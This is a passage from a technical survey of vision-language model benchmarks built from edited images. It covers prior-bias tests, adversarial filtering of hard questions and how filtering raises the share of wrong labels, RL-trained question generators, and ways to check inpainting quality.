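Sun and colleagues point out that biased answers far outnumber other answers, and conclude that the models systematically follow priors. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, and on an altered image that answer is the one that would usually be right, so every definite mistake counts as biased even if the model was guessing. Open-ended questions make it possible to distinguish a miscount from an error that follows a prior, but the paper doesn't break down its results by question format. The bias rate for Vo and colleagues' counting questions is stronger evidence, because a model could have given any number.

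GPT-5's average also combines very different results. Its accuracy on the altered images fell from 93.2% to 15.1% for counting and from 97.1% to 57.7% for missing parts. But for common objects it rose from 72.6% to 85.1%, which would not happen if the model simply followed its priors.

### Brain scans with a tumour from another scan

The brain scans come from BraTS 2023, a collection of MRI scans with outlines of each tumour. MRI can record the same slice of brain in several ways, and tissue that looks dark in one may look bright in another. Sun and colleagues used two types, T1 and T2-FLAIR, which BraTS supplies already aligned. For each of 1,251 patients they took the slice with the largest tumour area and swapped the brightness values inside the tumour:

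C = (1−M)·I_T1 + M·I_FLAIR

M is 1 inside the tumour and 0 elsewhere, and I_T1 and I_FLAIR are the two scans of the slice. This is the composite formula for inpainting, with a second scan in place of a network's output. The result C looks like a T1 scan except in the tumour. Swapping the two scans gives a second altered image of the slice. This produces 2,502 altered images in all, and the test uses 250 of them.

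The model has to judge whether the tumour and the tissue around it come from the same type of scan, which requires no diagnosis. A biased model would answer that they do, as would be true of a real scan.

On average, the eight models were right about 53.4% of the original scans and 34.6% of the altered ones. These figures add up to 88, and no model's total reached 100, which a program could get by always answering that the scan was normal. Gemma-3-12B did best on the altered scans, with 66.8%, but it was right about only 31.1% of the originals, so it probably called most scans inconsistent whether or not they were. A high PFER on this task therefore doesn't show that a model detected the mismatch but answered from prior expectations, because the models may be unable to detect it.

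The same sum is informative for the other domains. The table shows averages over the eight models.

| | Correct, originals | Correct, altered | Sum | PFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 85.7 | 53.9 | 139.6 | 45.5 |
| Missing parts | 84.2 | 52.8 | 137.0 | 43.3 |
| Counting | 83.1 | 17.0 | 100.1 | 77.9 |
| Fashion | 66.1 | 29.5 | 95.6 | 68.4 |
| Brain scans | 53.4 | 34.6 | 88.0 | 59.2 |

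For common objects and missing parts, the models' answers clearly depended on what the image showed. For counting and fashion, the average scores were no better than a program could get without seeing the image, though GPT-5 reached 108 and 112. The comparison is rough because some original images have several altered versions and others have one.

Sun and colleagues also gave each model the original and altered images together, without indicating which was which. Seven of the eight models improved, GPT-5 by 7.8 points. But on questions about missing parts, average accuracy fell by 17.4 points. The researchers suggest that including the intact object may have strengthened the models' bias toward treating the part as present.

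### What an unusual picture tests

PriVE-Bench is deliberately difficult. Before each question, the prompt reminds the model of the usual fact, for example that birds have two wings. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning, or set it to the minimum where a model required some. GPT-5's accuracy of 46.7% was measured under these conditions, and the paper does not report results without the misleading reminder for comparison.

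When Vo and colleagues reminded models of the subject by printing its name, such as "Adidas", above each picture, average accuracy fell from 17.1% to 12.6%. A sentence that states the usual fact might lower accuracy more than a name does. But the models had already failed most of the questions without any reminder, so the wording of PriVE-Bench's prompts can't fully explain its results.

Giving the usual answer may not always be a fault. In an invented example, one dog photograph in 100,000 shows a dog with five legs, and a model detects a fifth leg in 99% of those photographs but also in 0.1% of the normal ones, where a tail or a shadow looks like a leg. Among ten million photographs, the model would make 99 correct detections and about 10,000 false ones, so "four" would be the right answer about 99% of the time that it detected a fifth leg. Answering "four" every time would score zero on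 a test where every dog has five legs.

This defence works only where the visual evidence is weak. People needed two seconds to count the legs in Vo and colleagues' pictures, so the evidence there was strong. And someone who asks how many legs a dog in a photograph has may well have noticed something odd about it, so the usual answer is less likely to be right than it is for dog photographs in general.

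Resistance to priors is different from stability under ordinary changes to a scene. A model that answers "four" whenever it is asked how many legs a dog has would pass any invariant test but fail on the five-legged dog. Another model might count the five legs correctly, then change its answer when a bystander is removed from the photograph.

The kind of edit also affects scores. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 31.9% and InternVL3.5-8B 31.0% on the missing parts in PriVE-Bench, far below their results on the removed objects in BEAF. Qwen3-VL-8B did about as badly on the missing parts in Luo and colleagues' test, which used different images and questions, so the reminders in PriVE-Bench are probably not the main reason for Qwen3-VL-8B's low score there.

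## Generating tests automatically and keeping those a model fails

Vo and colleagues decided what to alter in each kind of picture and checked the results themselves. That work has to be repeated once models can pass the test, so researchers have tried to automate more of it. In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) turned open-ended questions from 20 existing datasets into 9,018 multiple-choice ones. But they reused the datasets' pictures, which limits what the questions can be about.

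*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates picture creation as well. Its pipeline plans, generates and edits each picture, attaches questions, and then discards every candidate that a chosen filtering model answers correctly. The remaining questions are difficult for that model by design, which affects what anyone can conclude from the scores.

### From a written plan to a finished question

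A designer writes a plain-language description of what to test, such as whether a model notices that an ordinary object has been swapped for one that doesn't belong. The designer also supplies a schema, which lists the fields that every item must have. The pipeline then works as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 turns the description into specifications, one per item. One of them calls for a photograph of a busy warehouse with a roll of masking tape on a lower shelf, an edit that replaces only the tape with a bagel, and four yes/no questions with their answers.
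2. Image models (two versions of FLUX.2, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) draw the original picture and make the edit. A real photograph can take the place of the drawn original.
3. A program attaches the questions and answers from the specification.
4. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the filtering model, answers the questions, and the program discards the candidates it gets right.
5. People inspect the rest. They can accept or reject a candidate, correct its question or answer, or repair a small part of the image.

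Let C be the set of candidates. For a candidate x, e(x) is 1 if the filtering model's answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and v(x) is 1 if the reviewer accepts the candidate. Then

retained = {x in C : e(x) = 0}

final test = {x* : x is retained and v(x) = 1}

where x* is the candidate after any corrections.

To repair an image, the reviewer draws a box around the defect. The program sends only the box and its surroundings to Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, then blends the new patch P' into the old patch P:

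P* = A·P' + (1−A)·P

This is the composite formula for inpainting, except that A falls gradually from 1 to 0 at the edge of the repair, which hides the seam. Twenty people compared four ways of removing an object from 20 images and preferred this one in 93.5% of the 400 comparisons. They chose Gemini's edit of the whole picture in 4%, and the same patch pasted in with a hard edge in 2.5%.

Lan, Sun and colleagues estimate that of every 100 candidates like the warehouse, about 50 pass the filter. Reviewers accept 30 of those as they are, repair 10 and reject 10. At that rate, 100 finished items cost $43–55 in model fees and take 1.5–2.9 hours of human work.

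### Six models on SABRE-Prior

The main test built this way, SABRE-Prior, has 600 images and 1,000 questions. It consists of four subsets of 100 cases each:

- Context, where an unexpected object replaces an ordinary one, as in the warehouse;
- Texture, where an object has the wrong material, such as a mug with a furry surface;
- Attribute, where an object has an unusual number of parts, such as a chair with five legs;
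- Language Elicitation, where the question suggests an answer that the image can't support, such as what is inside a closed box, and the correct option is "unknown".

Each Context or Texture case is an edited pair with four yes/no questions, and a model gets credit only if it answers all four correctly. The other subsets have one question per case. The table gives the percentage of cases each model got right in July 2026.

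| | Context | Texture | Attribute | Language Elicitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 40 | 17 | 58 | 31.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7 | 52 | 17 | 17 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 | 46 | 14 | 29 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (filtering model) | 0 | 52 | 26 | 11 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 28 | 20 | 23 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 28 | 16 | 23 | 17.8 |

The researchers switched off extended reasoning for at least four of the six models and asked all six for an answer without an explanation, so the scores measure quick answers.

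On Context, the average is 4.2%, lower than the 6.3% that random guessing would give on four yes/no questions. But the models were not guessing, since nearly all the failures come from one of the four questions. The next table shows this for the warehouse example. Its figures are percentages of correct answers over all Context cases.

| | Correct answer | Average of six models | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
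|---|---|---|---|
| Original: is the tape visible? | Yes | 90.5 | 97 |
| Original: is a bagel visible? | No | 79.0 | 82 |
| Edited: is the tape visible? | No | 11.7 | 0 |
| Edited: is a bagel visible? | Yes | 72.3 | 86 |

The models usually reported the new object, but they also reported the old one. This looks like the effect of a prior, since tape is likely to be found in a warehouse, but a model may also mistake the bagel that replaced it for a roll of tape, because the design calls for a small object in a crowded scene and a replacement of similar size, colour or outline. The models also reported the unexpected object in 21% of the original images, which did not contain it, and a prior about warehouses would not lead them to expect a bagel.

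Mistakes about the old object in the edited image were much more common, at 88%. But Gemini scored 0% on this question, so it made this mistake in every Context case in the test. Some of the imbalance must come from the filter, and only scores on the unfiltered candidates could show how much.

In the Language Elicitation subset, "Unknown" is always the correct option, so a program that always chose it would score 100%. The subset has no matching questions with visible answers, so it doesn't penalise a model for declining too often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads the overall ranking only because of this subset. On the other three subsets, Gemini 3.5 Flash averages 26.0%, Kimi K2.6 25.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 22.3%.

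Lan, Sun and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on five older tests of conflicts between images and expectations. Its scores ranged from 60.3% on Vo and colleagues' test to 90.0% on VLind-Bench, compared with 22.3% on SABRE-Prior. They conclude that the older tests leave little room to measure progress, but acknowledge that Gemini scored low on SABRE-Prior partly because it was the model used to filter that test. The scoring also lowers the result, because all four answers in a group must be correct. A model that answered 80% of single questions correctly would get only 41% of groups right if its answers were independent.

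### How a filter collects wrong labels

A filtering model can fail a candidate because the question is hard or because the reference answer is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates have wrong reference answers, and the model answers 90% of the 980 valid ones correctly and fails the other 98. If it gives the true answer to the 20 mislabelled ones, the program marks those answers wrong and keeps all 20. The retained set then has 98 valid candidates and 20 mislabelled ones, so the mislabelled share has risen from 2% to 17%.

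A starting rate of 2% is not pessimistic. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average in ten widely used test sets. The error rate is likely to be higher for automatically edited images. By SABRE's estimate, 20 of the 50 retained Context candidates needed repair or rejection, so at least 20 of the original 100 were flawed.

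Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general formula:

θ = π·c / f

Here π is the share of all candidates that are mislabelled, c is the share of mislabelled candidates that pass the filter, f is the share of all candidates that pass, and θ is the share of retained candidates that are mislabelled. In the example, π is 2%, c is 100% and f is 11.8%, so θ is 17%.

By this formula, a better filtering model leaves a higher share of wrong labels in the retained set. If the model answers 99% of the valid candidates correctly, only about 10 real failures remain alongside the 20 bad labels, so about two thirds of the retained labels are wrong. In practice c is somewhat below 100%, because a model's mistake can happen to match the wrong label. On yes/no questions, every mistake on a mislabelled candidate matches the wrong label. If the model in the first example also errs on 10% of the mislabelled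 candidates, 18 of the 20 are kept and the share of wrong labels is 15.5%.

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by the object they show. Other researchers had relabelled its 50,000 validation images from scratch and judged 11.1% of the original labels to be wrong. Of the 1,892 images that 66 image classifiers all got "wrong", 61% of those with a clear verdict were mislabelled. Keeping only the images that every classifier got "wrong" retained about 21% of the mislabelled images, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

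Keeping only the visual questions that models fail also raises the share with disputed answers. Guo calls an official answer in VQA v2 disputed if fewer than half of the ten annotators gave it. In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19% had a disputed answer. The share was typically 44% among questions that a single vision-language model failed, and 66% among those that six models all failed. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, but a model that disagrees with it has not clearly made a mistake.

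Human review can undo the damage if it catches enough of the bad labels. In the example with 98 real failures, reviewers would have to catch 18 of the 20 bad labels just to bring the rate back to 2%. The evidence from published tests is mixed. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops. Its builders removed 2,280 images with doubtful labels, but 32% of the images it took from ImageNet still have no correct label among the accepted answers. AdVQA, which Sheng and colleagues built from questions that a live model answered incorrectly, has a lower share of disputed answers (10.5%) than VQA v2. Guo suggests that this is because other workers had removed invalid questions.

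Filtering finds hard images as well as badly labelled ones. Guo took the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers failed and gave them to 36 other classifiers, which got 22% right. Two separate relabellings confirmed that the given label was the only one that applied to 444 of these images, and the same 36 classifiers got 44% of those right. The confirmed images were therefore difficult, but the score on the full set overstated their difficulty.

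### What a score on retained questions measures

Even with perfect labels, a model's score on a retained set doesn't show how often it fails in general. In the example, the filtering model answers about 90% of the valid candidates correctly. If it gives the same answers each time, it scores 0% on the retained set, because the filter removed every question it got right.

By SABRE's estimates, Gemini 3.5 Flash got about 50 of 100 Context candidates entirely right, and 30 of those it failed were valid without repair. If the 50 it got right were all valid, it failed roughly 38% of the valid candidates, or 44% if the 10 repaired ones also count as failures, compared with 100% of the finished Context subset.

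Filtering also lowers the scores of models that had no part in it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidates are easy and every model has a 97% chance of answering each one correctly, while 100 are hard and the chance is 10%. Every model's accuracy on the full set is then about 88%. The filtering model fails about 27 easy candidates and 90 hard ones, so 117 remain. A second model should answer about 26 of the 27 correctly but only 9 of the 90, which gives it a score of 30% on the retained set. Its score drops because most of the candidates the first model fails are hard for every model.

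The other five models also score low on SABRE-Prior (18–31%), which shows that the filter did not just collect failures peculiar to Gemini 3.5 Flash. But these scores don't show that the models fail on most pictures of unusual objects. The models could handle most such pictures well and still score low if they shared a minority of difficult cases with Gemini.

The example also shows why a ranking that includes the filtering model is unfair. Both models are equally good, but the one used for filtering scores 0% and the other 30%. If the other model had been used for filtering, the scores would have been reversed.

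Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) observed this with 18 text models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer from one model's internal representations, then ranked all 18 models on the remaining questions. When the filter was based on the same pretrained model as the model being tested, nearly every model fell several places in the ranking and none rose. The strongest filters also lowered the scores on one dataset from mostly 80–90% to 35–45%, which were so close together that a few questions could change the order. Human annotators had also agreed less often on the questions that remained.

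The disadvantage is less clear on SABRE-Prior. Under the retained-set formula, Gemini 3.5 Flash would score zero on every subset if nothing changed after the filter. It scored 0% on Context, but 11% on Language Elicitation, 26% on Attribute and 52% on Texture, where it tied for first place. Reviewers altered some candidates after filtering, and a model may answer differently on a second run. But repairing Texture cases as often as Context ones (10 in 40) would not account for 52%. The filter seems to have been much less strict on some subsets than on others, so Gemini's average across the four is hard to interpret.

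Other researchers avoid the problem by not selecting items based on whether a model fails them. Luo and colleagues sent an image back for editing only when at least two of three annotators still saw the removed part, noticed strong traces of editing or could not find the part in the original. *VTK-Bench* (2026) describes a test whose developers check each item for construction errors by running a model on it, but keep well-designed items whatever the model answers. Scores on such tests still depend on which objects and edits the researchers chose, but they reflect models' successes as well as their failures.

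### Confusing photographs without edits

*NaturalBench* (2024) also uses models to find difficult material, but its photographs are unedited. A program searches captioned photographs for pairs that CLIP or a similar model confuses, either by rating one photograph as a better match for the other's caption than for its own, or by rating one caption as a better match for the wrong photograph than for the right one. The paired photographs usually show similar scenes.

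ChatGPT then receives only the two captions, not the pictures, and writes two questions. The answer to one is "yes" for the first caption and "no" for the second, and the answers to the other are reversed. Some questions are multiple-choice instead. Two annotators answer each question from the photograph, with "unanswerable" as an option, and the researchers keep it only if both choose the same correct answer. This leaves 7,600 questions in English and 2,400 in Chinese and Hindi.

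This filter also keeps faulty items. Annotators discarded around 800 of about 2,000 pairs that CLIP had confused in the photograph collection Flickr30K. One caption fitted both pictures in each discarded pair, so CLIP had not clearly made a mistake.

The table gives the percentages of single answers and of whole four-answer groups that models got right on the English questions.

| | Single answers right | All four right |
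|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50.0 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 47.3 |
| o3 | 86.1 | 55.1 |
| People | 97.5 | 92.1 |

These models date from 2023 to 2025. None was used to select the questions, so the comparison is fairer than one that includes the filtering model. It may still not be entirely neutral, because LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder and could do especially badly on pictures that CLIP confuses.

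Many of the errors came from giving the same answer for both photographs. The researchers took the probability a model assigned to each answer and shifted the threshold for each group so that the model had to give each answer twice. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 14.4% to 49.7%. Part of the gain comes from the task being easier, since a random guess among the six ways to give each answer twice would be right one time in six. But the gains are far larger than that, so the models often had information about the difference between the photographs that did not change their answers.

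### Models trained to ask difficult questions

A filter can only choose among the candidates it receives. Two projects from 2026 instead train a model to write questions that another model will get wrong. Both use COCO photographs and focus mainly on how the questions are worded.

*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) borrows fuzzing from software testing, where a tester feeds a program many varied inputs to find one that makes it fail. Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes questions meant to make the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B fail. The smaller model receives a photograph, one of 24 skills to test, such as counting, and one of eight question styles, such as negation or a hypothetical change. One question about a picture of cars asks how many there would be after adding 20 more like the one on the left.

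For each photograph and skill, the writer produces several questions in different styles, and the target answers them. A question scores 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right and −1 if nobody could answer the question from the picture. Training then makes the writer more likely to produce questions like the highest-scoring one in each set and less likely to produce questions like the lowest-scoring one. After four rounds, the target's accuracy had fallen from 86.6% to 65.5%. Xu and colleagues stopped there because further training of the writer kept worsening the target's results but made the questions less effective against other models.

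GPT-4o did most of the judging and passed uncertain cases to people. Even on the cases it decided alone, it agreed with human annotators only 88% of the time, so training sometimes rewarded questions that the target model had answered correctly. In the final evaluation, people judged the answers and found 7.75% of the questions unanswerable.

The results on other models are less certain. In one table, GPT-4o fails 34.47% of the trained writer's questions, exactly the same rate as the target model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In another, GPT-4o answers 83.86% correctly, which would be a failure rate of 16.1%. If the second figure is right, GPT-4o fails the trained writer's questions about twice as often as questions it writes itself (7.6%), rather than the four or five times implied by the first figure.

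Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, use three models: a questioner, an answerer whose weaknesses they want to find, and a verifier that judges both. For each question, the questioner receives the reward

R = λ₁ · (δ₁ + δ₂) · V · (1 − C) − λ₂ · (1 − V)

V is 1 if the verifier classifies the question as valid and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the answer is correct. The questioner therefore receives a positive reward only for a valid question that the answerer gets wrong, and a penalty for an invalid one. δ₁ is high if the question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same image, and δ₂ is high if few earlier questions began with the same words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

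With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and answerer, the answerer failed 32.2% of valid questions before this training and 47.6% after it. It failed 50.7% when the questioner had first been trained on existing collections of difficult questions. In each case, 83% to 87% of the questions were valid. Jain and colleagues also sorted the questions by the skills they required and found 36 skills, such as path tracking and threat assessment, that none of the compared methods had covered. Language models created these categories, so 36 is only a rough measure of how much was new.

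The failure rate depends as much on the questioner's reward as on the answerer. Without the two diversity terms in the reward, the rate rose to 66.7%, even though the answerer had the same weaknesses. The rate rose because the questioner kept repeating a few kinds of question that the answerer often failed, such as those beginning "How many". A stronger answerer, Qwen3-VL-8B, failed 29.4% of the questions from a questioner trained against it, and 39.0% when the questioner was larger.

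Gemini 3 Flash, which took no part in the training, produced these validity and failure figures. People agreed with it on 80% of a sample of validity judgements and on 75% of a sample of failures. If the disagreements were random, they would make the methods look more alike than they are, so they probably don't explain the gain from training. But people disputed a quarter of the sampled failures, so many of the failures need checking before anyone uses them as test questions.

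## Checking that edited images are fair tests

An image-editing error can be mistaken for an error by the model being tested. Suppose an inpainting model removes the surfboard from the beach photograph, and a vision-language model still answers "yes" when asked whether the image contains a surfboard. The vision-language model may have failed to use the image, but the table lists four other possible explanations.

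| Explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Failed edit | Half of the surfboard is still there | People compare the two images, or an object detector searches the edited area |
| Wrong label | COCO's annotators missed another surfboard in the distance | People answer the question without knowing the expected answer |
| Remaining clue | The surfboard's shadow is still on the sand | People look for shadows and fragments, or a second editor repeats the removal |
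| Disturbance | A smeared patch changes how the encoder represents the whole scene | The editor repaints an equally large patch of plain sand, and the tester sees whether answers change |
| Failure to use the image | The sand is clean, and the model goes by what beaches usually contain | None directly, but ruling out the others makes it more likely |

If the edit fails or the label is wrong, the object is in the image, so "yes" is correct but is scored as an error. When an edit removes a surfboard but leaves its shadow or a smear, the correct answer is "no", but a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model relies on its priors, since the edit created that clue. Clues that belong to the scene are fair, so a model that infers a surfboard from a man in a wetsuit on the beach is making the error the test is meant to find.

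Failed edits also lower the scores of models that use the image. If 10% of removals leave the object clearly visible and the expected answer is still "no", a model that recognises every object correctly scores 90%, while a program that always answers "no" scores 100%.

### What people check

Agarwal and colleagues showed three annotators 4,960 edited images from IV-VQA, their set of invariant edits, each with its question and expected answer. The annotators marked each answer correct, wrong or ambiguous. Each accepted 95–98% of the answers, and all three accepted 91.3%. At least one annotator called the answer wrong in about 4% of cases and ambiguous in 5.7%. All three called it wrong for two images (0.04%).

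The researchers took this sample only from the 27,621 edits that had changed the answer of at least one of their three models. This was the right choice because faulty edits are more likely than sound ones to change an answer, so they are more common in this group. Suppose 2% of the 108,239 test edits were faulty and all of these changed an answer. A random sample of the whole test set would be about 98% sound, yet nearly 8% of the edits that changed an answer would be faulty. Because the annotators checked edits from this group, their 91.3% figure applies directly to the errors that the study counted against the models, and wrong expected answers can't explain most of those errors.

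The sample contains at most 100 edits for each of 65 question types, so it overrepresents rare types, and the true share across all flips could be higher or lower.

The annotators also saw the expected answer, and it is easier to agree with an answer than to arrive at it independently. They had no reason to reject a smeared image as long as the surfboard was still blue. The sample also contained no counting edits, on which the models did far worse.

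Moon and colleagues also looked for traces of editing when they built BEAF. SAM's masks and COCO's outlines cover an object but not its shadow, so LaMa could remove the object and leave the shadow. Other edited images contained afterimages or fragments. In the researchers' example, a cat's tail remains after the rest of the cat is removed, and both people and models can tell from it that there was a cat. Annotators retouched such images by hand or discarded them.

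This removes many clues, but it can't supply labels that were missing from the start. Moon and colleagues found that the models they tested failed most often to notice when traffic lights, vases and remote controls had been removed. They suspect that these objects are visually complex or rare in training data. Another possibility is that some of the pictures still contained a small traffic light or remote control that COCO's annotators had missed.

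The share of edits that pass inspection varies widely. Ye and colleagues kept 42% of GPT-4o's edits, whereas Vo and colleagues kept 91% of their altered animals. For SABRE's unexpected objects, Lan and colleagues estimate that 60% pass without repair, though reviewers see only the candidates that failed the filtering model's check. When many edits fail inspection, the finished test leans towards changes that the editor can make cleanly, which may be easier or harder for a model to see than the rejected ones.

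### What detectors and quality scores check

MERLIM has 31,373 edited images, too many to inspect as closely as BEAF's 1,727, so Villa and colleagues checked them with other neural networks. An edited image passed only if the object detector YOLOv7 found nothing in nearly the same place as the removed object, and the features that the image classifier ResNet50 extracted from the original and edited images had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

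"Nearly the same place" means an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.7. IoU is the area two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. This limit lets some failed edits through. If the lower half of a surfboard remains, the detector may draw a box half the size of the original. The IoU is then 0.5, so the image passes. Edits to small objects also pass the ResNet50 test more easily, because most of the picture hasn't changed.

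The researchers then ran another detector, Mask R-CNN, on both versions of every image. They report that 96.8% of the boxes in the edited images matched a box of the same class in the original with an IoU above 0.7. This figure combines boxes with a confidence above 0.5 and boxes with a confidence above 0.7, so it counts the second group twice. The share is 96.2% for boxes above 0.5 and 97.8% for those above 0.7.

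These results show that the edit left the rest of the picture mostly intact. They don't show that the object was removed, because a surfboard left in by mistake would match its own box in the original and raise the score. Rare faults also have little effect on the average. At the lower threshold there are about 14 boxes per image, and 0.7% of them, or 3,290, overlap poorly or not at all with any box of the same class in the original. If each of these boxes were in a different image, about one edited image in ten would contain something that the detector hadn't found in the original.

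Detectors are also a poor guide to the quality of the fill, since sand can look smeared without looking like an object. *ERASCORE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for fill quality. Because many fills can be acceptable, the score compares the fill with the visible parts of the original image, on the assumption that the sand behind a surfboard resembles the sand around it.

The method divides the picture into patches and uses the network DINOv2 to turn each patch into a vector that represents its content. For every patch t in the fill, it finds the most similar patch u anywhere in the unmasked part of the original:

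S = 1 − (1/n) · Σ_t max_u cos(f_t, g_u)

Here f_t and g_u are the vectors of the two patches, n is the number of patches in the fill, and negative similarities count as zero. A lower S is better. If a fill has four patches whose best matches have similarities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the average is 0.80 and S is 0.20.

DINOv2 is not very sensitive to blur, so a second term, P, repeats the search with features designed to reflect how similar two patches look to people. A third term, H, deals with invented objects. In one example, a removal method filled the hole with copies of balls that were already on the table. Each patch had an excellent match elsewhere in the picture, but the copies stood well in front of the tabletop that should have been visible. H uses estimated depth to penalise this, and equals 1 if there is nothing to penalise. The final score is the product:

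ERASCORE = S · P · H

Lee and colleagues had 117 people rank the results of different removal methods on 808 combinations of image and mask. ERASCORE's rank correlation with their judgements was 0.67, higher than any of 29 alternatives, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. A tester could use it to pick the best of several fills. But rankings don't provide a cut-off for when a fill is good enough, and with a correlation of 0.67, ERASCORE and people still disagree about many individual images. ERASCORE also judges only the area inside the mask. If the mask covers the surfboard but not its shadow, ERASCORE treats the shadow as a legitimate part of the scene and doesn't count it against the fill.

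### How artefacts change descriptions

*How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* tests whether imperfect fills affect what a model writes by comparing captions of original and partly reconstructed images. The researchers damaged the centre of each image by blanking it out, blanking it out with a soft edge, or compressing it heavily. They then restored the centre with three versions of Stable Diffusion. Captioning models, including BLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, described the original and restored images. The researchers did not train these models on the restored images.

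Captions were better where the restored picture was closer to the original. Caption quality correlated most strongly and consistently with the average squared difference between pixels and with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. The relationship was particularly strong on RefCOCOg, whose captions describe specific regions, and slightly weaker on plots of data over time. SSIM, a common measure of structural similarity, predicted caption quality poorly for ordinary photographs. On chest X-rays and pictures of sound recordings, the captions hardly varied with the quality of the restoration.

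These correlations are weaker evidence about artefacts than they seem. Each point is one version of Stable Diffusion combined with one kind of damage, so each dataset has at most nine points. Blanking out the centre also destroys more information than compressing it, so it should make both the picture and the caption less faithful even if the fill has no visible flaws. In one example, the caption changed from a man in a blue shirt to a woman in a blue shirt, which would be accurate if Stable Diffusion had painted a woman.

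The study's measurements inside an image encoder are more useful for judging removals. The researchers compared how much attention the encoder gave to each part of the original and restored pictures. The differences grew in the later layers and were consistently larger in the restored centre than around it. A bad fill therefore seems to affect mainly the area it covers. This is reassuring for a question about the colour of a surfboard on the other side of the picture, but less so for a question about whether the removed object is there, because the answer depends on the filled area. The experiment used a separate encoder and tested captions, not answers to questions, so the size of the effect on VQA is unknown.

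### Comparing models with people on the same edits

Another way to judge an edit is to measure how it affects people. If people describe the edited picture as though the object had gone, and a model doesn't, an obvious trace of the object left in the picture probably isn't the reason. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* compares 19 vision-language models with 227 people in this way. It uses descriptions instead of questions with a correct answer, and its measure is called Counterfactual Semantic Saliency (CSS).

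The pictures come from OSIE, a collection of complex everyday scenes. GPT-4o listed the objects in each scene, and a segmentation model outlined them. The researchers discarded any outline that covered more than 30% of the picture, then used Nano Banana 2 to remove the objects one at a time. This produced 1,306 edited versions of 307 scenes, three to six per scene.

Models and people received the same instruction, which was to guess in one sentence what might be happening. About ten people described each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same scene. Each model described each picture five times. Another network turned the sentences into vectors, and the score for a removed object o was

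CSS(o) = 1 − average cos(E(d), E(d'))

where d is a description of the original, d' is a description of the edited version, E gives the vector of a sentence, and the average covers all pairs. A high score means that removing the object changed the descriptions a lot. The object with the highest score is the most important one in its scene.

When a fishing rod was removed from one scene, people stopped mentioning fishing equipment and wrote of "a bunch of trash". For all 19 models, removing the rod mattered less than removing a white bird, which took up more of the picture. In such cases, the models often inferred the missing object's role from its surroundings and sometimes described the object as if it were still there.

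Across all scenes, the models' choice of the most important object matched people's 57–65% of the time, compared with 73% between two groups of people and about 25% for guessing. Agreement on the full ranking of objects (Kendall's τ) was 0.37–0.51 for models and 0.58 between people. The models' descriptions depended more than people's on whether the removed object was large, central or visually striking, and less on whether it was a person.

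The figure for human agreement may be somewhat too high. The researchers split the people who described each edited picture into two groups, but they don't report splitting those who described the original. If both groups' scores used the same descriptions of the original, any oddities in those descriptions would have affected both scores alike and made them agree more.

The gap also depends on how clear the human verdict was. The researchers split the scenes into quarters by how often a single description picked out the same object as all the descriptions together. The table gives the percentage of scenes with agreement on the most important object.

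| Scenes, by how clear the human verdict was | Average model and people | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Least clear quarter | 33.8 | 28.6 |
| Second quarter | 50.6 | 64.9 |
| Third quarter | 73.5 | 98.7 |
| Clearest quarter | 91.8 | 100 |

In the least clear quarter of scenes, models and people did not differ significantly, and people scored barely above chance. The near-perfect human scores in the lower two rows partly result from the sorting, because the researchers used the same people's descriptions to decide which scenes were clear. Still, the models scored well below people in the third quarter, and unclear scenes can't explain that gap.

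Fourteen annotators checked the removals, two for each edited picture. They compared the picture with the original, in which a red mask marked the object, and answered whether the object was gone. If either said "no", the researchers looked again and discarded the edit if it had failed. The researchers also claim that neither people nor models detected any artefacts, but they asked the annotators only about the removal and describe no test of whether anyone could recognise an edited picture.

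The researchers tested whether the results depended on the editor by repeating all 1,306 removals with the same masks in MAT, which works very differently from Nano Banana 2. All 19 models still agreed with people significantly less than people agreed with each other, and the differences in sensitivity to size, position, visual contrast and the presence of people remained. This makes it unlikely that a peculiarity of Nano Banana 2 caused the gap. But the researchers report new descriptions only from the models. If the human descriptions still came from Nano Banana 2's pictures, the models and the people saw different edits, which could itself have lowered their agreement.

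The researchers also measured how much each picture had changed outside the mask. For example, when Nano Banana 2 removed a television with a pink light behind it, the pink glow on the wall disappeared too. The changes outside the mask correlated only weakly with the size of the removed object (−0.17, where a negative value means that larger removals came with more change elsewhere). They affected people's and models' descriptions to a similar degree, except for GPT-5.4 nano, for which the association was weaker than for people.

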